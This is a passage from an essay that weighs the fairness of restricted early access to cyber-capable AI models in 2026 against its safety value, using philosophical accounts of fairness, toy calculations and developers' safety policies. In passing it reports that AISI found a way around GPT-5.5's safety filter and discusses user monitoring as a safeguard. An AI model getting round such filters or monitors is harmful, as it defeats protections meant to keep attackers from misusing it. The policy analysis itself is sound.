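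The wrong then depends on how the developer treats people. Anderson says people may exclude someone from a public discussion only if they first give them the benefit of the doubt, have demonstrated grounds, and leave them a reasonable chance to win back their place. We can extend these conditions to vetted access. A testing firm that must be a registered business for a year before applying for Red Team Access at least knows why it is excluded and can meet the condition by waiting. The organisations that lobbied Anthropic for months were in a weaker position because they depended on the company's goodwill, and Anderson thinks nobody should have to grovel for their share. Anthropic probably reduced this unfairness by opening direct applications in October, and it could have done so whether or not a rival had caught up.

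The American order of June 2026 looks worse by this test, because it shut out every foreign national regardless of their record. Anderson counts nationalism among the ideologies that rank people by supposed worth. But her guarantees are for the citizens of a democratic state, so she doesn't settle what a government or a company owes to foreigners. If the order was an insult, it would still have been an insult if it had lasted a week.

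Anderson's view may also imply that most exclusions aren't unfair. She asks that everyone have enough to stand as an equal, not that everyone have equal amounts of everything. In the United States, people need to be able to read English for that, but they don't need a foreign language. Most companies took a full part in economic life without Mythos Preview, so excluding them may not have been unjust, whether it lasted 52 weeks or 13. But as the capability spreads, it could create an injustice for the last ones left out. If insurers and customers come to expect every supplier to scan its code with such a model, a supplier without one can no longer take part as an equal.

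Duration also seems to matter, since a week's insult seems less bad than ten years of the same insult. Cass proposes a compromise in which nobody should suffer domination or stigma at any moment, but milder inequalities can be acceptable if they look fair over time. In one of Cass's examples, two flatmates agree that one will do all the housework this year and the other next year, because that is more efficient. Early access for defenders also has a known purpose, since the partners' repairs protect other people too. But unlike the flatmates, the outsiders never agreed to the arrangement and don't get a turn.

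Suppose that a share f of the original unfairness is a fixed insult and that the rest grows steadily with time. Cutting the lag to a quarter leaves

f + (1 − f)/4.

If half of the unfairness is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how long the exclusion lasts, 62.5 percent of the unfairness remains after the exclusion is shortened. In the earlier example, where preparation has diminishing returns, about 80 percent of the safety value remains. The same percentage of the unfairness would remain only if about 73 percent of it were fixed. Nobody knows how to measure the fixed share, f, and if people can only rank insults from bad to worse, no such number exists.

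### Who has to wait longest?

*The Political Value of Time* (Cohen, 2018) examines the waiting periods and deadlines that states often use to grant and deny the rights of citizenship. These separate those who belong from those who don't yet, though people tend to take them for granted. Cohen stresses that almost any exercise of freedom takes time, and that everyone has a limited amount of it. Waiting is therefore a loss even for people who eventually get everything they asked for. If a rule makes one group wait much longer than another, members of the first group may reasonably conclude that the people who made the rule value their time less.

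The waits for a model of the Mythos class differed widely in 2026.

| Who | What Anthropic offered them | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | Mythos Preview | 0 |
| About 150 more organisations, some of them running power, water and healthcare systems | Mythos Preview | 56 |
| Anyone willing to pay | Fable 5, which blocks many security requests | 63 |
| Business customers of Claude Security | Lists of flaws and patches made with Mythos 5 | 136 at most |
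| Individual bug hunters | The right to apply for the lowest tier | 182 |

A bug hunter could download GLM-5.3 about 39 days before being able to apply to Anthropic.

If Anthropic had gone through the same steps four times as fast, the utilities would have waited 14 days and the bug hunters about 46. Both groups would have lost a quarter as much time, which is consistent with costs and benefits shrinking equally when the safety value is steady. But the bug hunters would still have waited more than three times as long as the utilities. If their complaint is about their place in the queue, the faster schedule would not reduce it.

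Giving some people access before others may be justified. An attack on a water utility can hurt far more people than an attack on a bug hunter, so giving the utility access first need not insult anyone. A customer also has a weaker claim to a company's product than a citizen has to a vote in their state. But the American government helped decide who waited by objecting in April to an expansion of Project Glasswing.

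### Claims in proportion to their strength

John Broome's account in "Fairness" (1990) allows for a justified queue. In his sense, a claim is a reason for someone to get a good because others owe it to them. Fairness is purely comparative, and requires that people get the good in proportion to the strength of their claims. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that if all the candidates get the same amount, fairness is perfect, even if that amount is nothing. A developer that shuts out everyone is therefore perfectly fair to the outsiders. This explains why CrowdStrike's competitors could make a complaint in April that they couldn't have made if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

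Suppose two firms have equal claims to a year's use of a model, and one gets it from the start. The other falls 52 weeks short with a 52-week lag and 13 weeks short with a 13-week lag, so the shorter lag again leaves 25 percent of the shortfall. The result is different when the claims are unequal. If a hospital's claim has a strength of 4 and an online shop's has a strength of 3, and the hospital gets the model for all 52 weeks, the shop's proportionate share is 39 weeks. The shop falls 39 weeks short of that share with the 52-week lag, but gets all of it with the 13-week lag.

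| Lag for the shop | Weeks of use in the year | Compared with its proportionate share |
|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 0 | 39 too few |
| 13 weeks | 39 | Exactly right |
| 4 weeks | 48 | 9 too many |

Cutting the lag from 52 weeks to 13 removes all the unfairness and may preserve much of the safety value. Cutting it again, to four weeks, brings some unfairness back, this time to the hospital, which is odd because the hospital has lost nothing. Broome can reply that fairness isn't the only thing that matters, and that there may be other reasons to give people what they have a claim to. In practice, though, nobody can say whether a shop's claim is three quarters as strong as a hospital's. For goods that can't be divided, Broome proposes lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim, but critics argue that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. Working out how many weeks each applicant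 should wait would be no easier.

### When a few weeks' lead is worth a lot

The hospital does lose something if it competes with the shop. In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), Harry Brighouse introduces a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, published in 2006, about positional goods, whose value to the people who have them depends on how much they have compared with others. Education is a common example, because a degree helps less in getting a job when the other applicants also have one. Freiman's *Priority and Position* quotes Brighouse and Swift's conclusion about such cases: "the only way to give more to some is to give less to others". If early access to a model is a positional good, the people left out would be better off if the developer gave it to nobody.

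In a hypothetical market, 100 equally good testing firms share 100 contracts, so each wins one. A firm with the model would be three times as likely to win any given contract as a firm without it.

| Firms with the model | Contracts won by each firm without it | Loss per excluded firm | Total loss to excluded firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 6.4 |

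When access widens from 10 firms to 90, the total loss from exclusion falls by more than half, but each firm still without the model loses almost four times as much as before. The total therefore doesn't show the increased loss to each remaining firm. Wider access can keep making those firms worse off for as long as it reaches their competitors first.

The timing of a lead can also matter more than its length. Suppose testing firms bid for three-year contracts every May. A firm that lacks the model for three weeks in May may lose three years of work, while a firm that lacks it for 20 weeks in autumn and winter may lose none. If the model is announced on 7 April, a 13-week lag and a 52-week lag both cover the whole of May, so shortening the lag from 52 weeks to 13 does not reduce the loss. This resembles a need that expires, except that the firm loses the contract only because a competitor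 has the model.

The loss from exclusion is only partly positional. Drawing on Brighouse and Swift's remarks, Freiman tests whether a good is positional by asking whether a larger supply could help the worse off without changing their relative position. By this test, finding flaws in one's own code is mostly not positional, because a hospital that repairs its systems is safer even if every other hospital has done the same. An exception may arise when attackers pick the weakest target, since repairs at one hospital can then send them to the next. Winning customers is largely positional, so the argument fits the sales CrowdStrike's competitors lost much better than the protection hospitals lost.

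Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, rejects Brighouse and Swift's claim that levelling down helps the worse off, and returns to the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good" in 1976. On Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as old master paintings and leadership jobs. The supply of access to an AI model can grow, because a developer can add customers as long as it has the computing power. The contracts awarded in a given month are much closer to Hirsch's examples, and so is being first. A fixed supply also matters little in practice when good substitutes are available. A rival's model is a substitute for access, so it can end the race for a place in Glasswing without changing who holds the contracts.

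Hirsch also thought that competition for positional goods tends to waste effort. When more people want leadership jobs, employers require more education, and applicants do more to win the same number of jobs. Organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic may have wasted effort in a similar way. If a shorter lag makes a place worth less, they should lobby less. But if the most valuable contracts come in the first weeks, a place is worth nearly as much as before and they have no reason to stop.

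Positional effects also matter to people who don't mind inequality as long as everyone has enough, because what counts as enough can depend on what others have. In another article, Cass discusses this as a reason for them to favour a fairly equal distribution of positional goods.

### What happens when restricted models keep coming?

So far the developer has withheld one model. If a new restricted capability appears every r months and each takes L months to spread, the people left out are behind for a share

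min(1, L/r)

of the time. This assumes regular releases, each better than the last, and the same people left out every time. Without the cap, L/r is also the average number of restricted models that they are still waiting to match.

| Lag, L | Months between releases, r | Share of time behind | Average number of models behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 100% | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 0.67 |
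| 2 | 1.5 | 100% | 1.33 |

Cutting the lag from 12 months to 4 leaves the excluded people fewer models behind, but they are still always behind. Cutting it to 2 gives them some time on equal terms, but if developers also release restricted models twice as often, they are always behind again. Someone who adds up inequality as McKerlie describes would look at the last column, at least if each model widens the gap by the same amount. Someone who agrees with Anderson that this kind of exclusion affects people's standing would care more about the share of time spent behind, which is 100 percent in three of the four rows.

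For a fair comparison, we have to count the safety value per year too. From the second row to the last, each restriction lasts half as long, but there are twice as many. Suppose each model enables separate harms. If withholding prevents a steady amount of harm each week, the yearly benefit stays the same, as the yearly exclusion does. If preparation has diminishing returns, as in the earlier example, the yearly benefit rises by about half, because defenders get twice as many of the valuable first weeks. If useful preparation takes 16 weeks, the yearly benefit falls to zero. The rise by half is optimistic, because it requires defenders to do twice as much repair work in a year, and in May some open-source maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

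In 2026 the two main companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each released a restricted model about every 70 days on average. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, then Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber by August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Not every release was more capable, since GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from the public model mainly in refusing less.

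If new models come out 70 days apart and rivals take 143 days to catch up, as GLM-5.3 did with Mythos Preview, unapproved testers who need exploits would always be behind, by about two models on average. For ordinary code review, GPT-5.5 caught up in 16 days, so testers would be behind about 23 percent of the time. Both figures assume that rivals match every model as fast as they matched Mythos Preview, which nobody has shown.

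There is little sign that restricted releases sped up during 2026. The gap between OpenAI's grew from less than seven weeks in spring to between two and three months in autumn, and the gap between Anthropic's stayed about the same or grew slightly. So 2026 looks more like the first two rows of the table, where the lag shrinks but releases don't speed up, than the last row. AISI's estimate of how far open models trail fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. At the midpoints of those ranges, those excluded go from about 3.5 models behind to about 2.4. They would still always be behind until the lag fell below 70 days.

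For a defender, getting approved can matter more than the lag. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June got Mythos 5 a week later, without waiting for a rival model. Approval at OpenAI didn't always end the wait, since only some Daybreak Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber at first.

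## Does "others will release it anyway" count equally against both sides?

However unfair the queue for a restricted model may be, its developer can tell the people waiting that someone else will soon offer an equivalent. Attackers will soon have one too, which leads to an argument for releasing the model now:

1. A developer answers only for the difference its choice makes.
2. If a rival will release an equivalent after a lag of L, the developer's choice makes a difference only until then.
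3. L is a few months.
4. So a developer that releases now answers for a few months of extra misuse, however much misuse follows later.

The claim about a few months has some support, since GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is harder to defend the claims that a developer is responsible only for the difference it makes, and that this difference ends when a rival catches up.

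### Glover on "someone else will do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined a family of excuses that includes "If I don't do it, someone else will". He expected most people not to take this excuse very seriously, but he found it very hard to challenge, especially for people who judge decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences. They have little to object to if the same harm follows either way.

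Sometimes the harm isn't quite the same either way. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, explains that an act that seems to make no difference can make some through what Glover calls spirals. For example, it may influence what other people do next. Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A developer that withholds a model might likewise make it easier for a competitor to withhold one. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

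Under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle", Glover also discusses an objection that doesn't depend on consequences. The objection is that people should refuse to take part in a wrong even if it will happen without them. A developer that accepts this can't point to Z.ai to excuse either a dangerous release or an unfair exclusion. If it unfairly excluded a bug hunter in April, the exclusion was still unfair even though the bug hunter downloaded GLM-5.3 in August.

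### Comparing a model with what people already have

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a related test for open-weight models. It is based on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Anyone applying the test has to name a threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of extra risk, and consider how hard it would be to defend against. Under this test, for example, an open model's ability to write scam emails is a poor reason to withhold it if criminals can already write equally convincing ones.

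The result depends on which models count as already available. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the risk of a serious attack by 10 percent over whatever was available before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together the five models raise the risk by 61 percent.

Glover's example of the baked bean bandits, a key point in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), has the same structure. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, yet all the villagers go hungry. Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm instead of none. The example fits the five developers better than it fits one developer racing a rival,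 because a single release can supply every attacker.

A fixed baseline keeps gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, measures how much a model helps novices make biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A rival's release today can't lower a model's risk rating against either baseline, but it can lower the safeguards OpenAI requires.

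### What the safety policies allow

A section of OpenAI's framework called "Marginal risk" covers the case where another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
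- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it first appeared. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival is an open-weight model, because almost any filter protects better than safeguards that users can remove. The decision then depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. Under another passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't itself require a public announcement.

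On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate Astra as Critical. The old wording apparently still applied, because *Path to Astra* linked to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which includes a short version of the clause about rivals.

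A rival's behaviour can lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but under Anthropic's policy, in the version effective from 8 July 2026, it can trigger stronger ones. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of rivals, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

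Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the change was smaller than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Critics still object to the loss of a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

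GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to take very costly measures, so the company had an incentive not to. A clause about rivals creates a similar incentive, because a company that would profit from a release has a reason to conclude that a competitor's model is equivalent and badly protected.

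Companies can do more than these policies require. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can pause even when its policy doesn't require it to. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic was therefore willing, at least for six weeks, to give up part of its lead without a promise from anyone else.

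### The same discount for excluded users

A developer that counts only the extra months of misuse should also count only the extra months of exclusion. In the earlier example, a rival's progress cuts the harm prevented from 10 units to 2.5 and the loss to excluded users from 5 to 1.25. If the developer discounts only the harm, it compares 2.5 with 5 and wrongly releases the model. If it discounts only the exclusion, it compares 10 with 1.25 and becomes far too confident in withholding.

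OpenAI's clause could encourage the first mistake. In it, OpenAI notes that a rival's release limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk, but doesn't mention that the release also gives refused users an alternative. The release therefore reduces both the safeguards' benefit and the burden they place on those users.

Consistency doesn't require discounting the costs and benefits of withholding by the same percentage, though. A tester whose employer forbids Chinese models gains nothing from GLM-5.3, so there is no reason to discount that tester's loss. There is also no reason to discount any part of the unfairness that doesn't depend on how long the exclusion lasts.

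### When the rival's model has different safeguards

The argument that "someone else will release it" assumes that another developer's release would have the same effect as one's own. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, the potential for misuse depends on the safeguards each one adds.

Suppose a developer could release a model now, a rival will release an equivalent in week 20, and an open-weight version without working safeguards will be available by week 52. Suppose also that safeguards, where they exist, stop every attacker without hindering ordinary users. The table shows how long withholding delays attackers and ordinary users.

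| Developer's version | Rival's version | Delay for attackers | Delay for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | No safeguards | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| No safeguards | Safeguards | 52 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Safeguards | Either | None | 20 weeks |

The two delays match only in the first row. In the second row, the developer can't excuse an unguarded release by pointing to a guarded rival, because attackers would gain 52 weeks, not 20. In the third row, withholding adds no safety, because attackers couldn't have used the developer's version anyway. Real filters fall between these extremes. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's filter, and Fable 5's filter also blocked harmless work.

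The developer also has to allow for errors in its forecast of when a rival will release a similar model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. A developer that plans to withhold a model for 20 weeks can change course if a rival's arrives in week 3. But a developer that publishes its weights because it expects a rival in week 20 can't take them back if the rival takes two years. If it sells access through its own service instead, it can still tighten the filters or close the service.

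### Could releasing a model bring the rival's forward?

The lag can also depend on whether the developer releases its model, because competitors can use a public model in their research or train on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes this drawback and suggests that safeguards against using a model for AI research might reduce it. It says that Anthropic has begun to try this, but doesn't estimate how much time competitors gain.

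Suppose a developer could release a model with good safeguards today. An open-weight developer would need 143 days to publish an equivalent without safeguards, or 113 days if it could learn from the public version. Withholding the model would therefore delay attackers by 30 days and ordinary users by 143. If each day of delay for attackers prevents 5 units of harm and each day without access deprives users of 3 units of benefit, withholding prevents 150 units of harm but loses 429 units of benefit, so the developer should release the model. Withholding would be better only if the public version sped up the open-weight developer by more than about 86 days.

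The 30 days may understate the harm if the help also speeds up the open-weight developer's next model, and the one after that.

Competitors can learn from an announcement even without access to the model. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, other developers learned that a model could do this and that the work was worth funding. Anthropic could have avoided this by keeping the result secret too, but then hospitals and banks would not have been warned.

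We can't tell how large these effects are from GLM-5.3's release date. GPT-5.5 had been public since April, and Fable 5 was available for part of the 80 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. We don't know how long Z.ai would have taken without either model.

### Two developers who expect each other to release

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equivalent models ready to release. Neither model has safeguards that stop attackers. If both developers withhold their models, attackers and excluded users wait until week 40, when a third company will publish an open-weight version. As in the earlier example of fixed costs, each week of delay prevents 5 units of harm and deprives excluded users of 3 units of benefit, and a developer spends 26 units to set up its restriction.

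A believes that B will release in week 12. Holding back until then would gain A 2 units a week, or 24 in total, but A would lose a fixed 26 units however long it waits. So A releases immediately. B believes the same about A and does the same. Each cites a lag of 12 weeks, but the actual lag is zero because both act on that forecast.

The table shows the harm prevented, minus the losses to excluded users and the fixed costs, for each pair of choices.

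| | B releases now | B holds until week 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 0 | −26 |
| A holds until week 40 | −26 | 28 |

When both developers release, safety value and exclusion cost both fall to zero, so the argument that others will release it anyway counts equally against both sides. The result is still 28 units worse than if both had waited, because each developer treated the lag as fixed when it depended on what they both did.

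If A could be sure that B would wait, A would add 54 units by waiting too (the difference between 28 and −26). Conditional promises, such as Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments, can therefore help. But they may not be enough when a developer also cares about profit. If A would earn more than the equivalent of 54 units by being the only seller, and gives its profit the same weight as everyone else's welfare, it will release even if it trusts B completely. Getting both companies to wait would then require a rule that someone outside them can enforce. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations, and OpenAI argues that global standards could help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

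An agreement between A and B would also bring back the loss to excluded users, who could no longer turn to the other company and would lose 120 units over the 40 weeks. An agreement between the two main sellers of a product also deserves some suspicion, because it could protect their prices as well as the public. The agreement between A and B would protect no one from attackers after week 40 unless the open-weight developer joined it.

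### What if withholding changes nothing for rivals?

Anthropic's restraint may have been useful even though OpenAI and Z.ai released comparable models within months. The benefit of withholding, B(L), depends on repairs and on attackers giving up during the lag, not on slowing down rivals.

The argument in Anthropic's policy about careless developers setting the pace also applies less to withholding than to pausing. A developer that stops training falls behind and may lose the ability to do useful safety research, while one that keeps a finished model from the public can continue training the next, as Anthropic did. Withholding gives up revenue, which could slow the developer later, but Glasswing members were to pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out.

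A more serious objection is that withholding can send users to models with weaker safeguards. Hugging Face's team did no harm by switching during the July break-in, but less honest users can switch too. OpenAI's framework counts user monitoring as a safeguard, but OpenAI can't monitor people who run an open-weight model themselves.

Suppose 40 unskilled criminals would have used a company's filtered service, and its monitors would have caught half of them. If the company withholds the model and all 40 turn to an open-weight one, 20 more of them succeed. Nobody has counted how many people switch for this reason, and skilled attackers would probably prefer the open-weight model anyway. Withholding can increase harm in this way only once a good substitute exists. For building attacks, no open-weight model was good enough until GLM-5.3. From then on, a restriction that had prevented harm in spring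 could have started to increase it.
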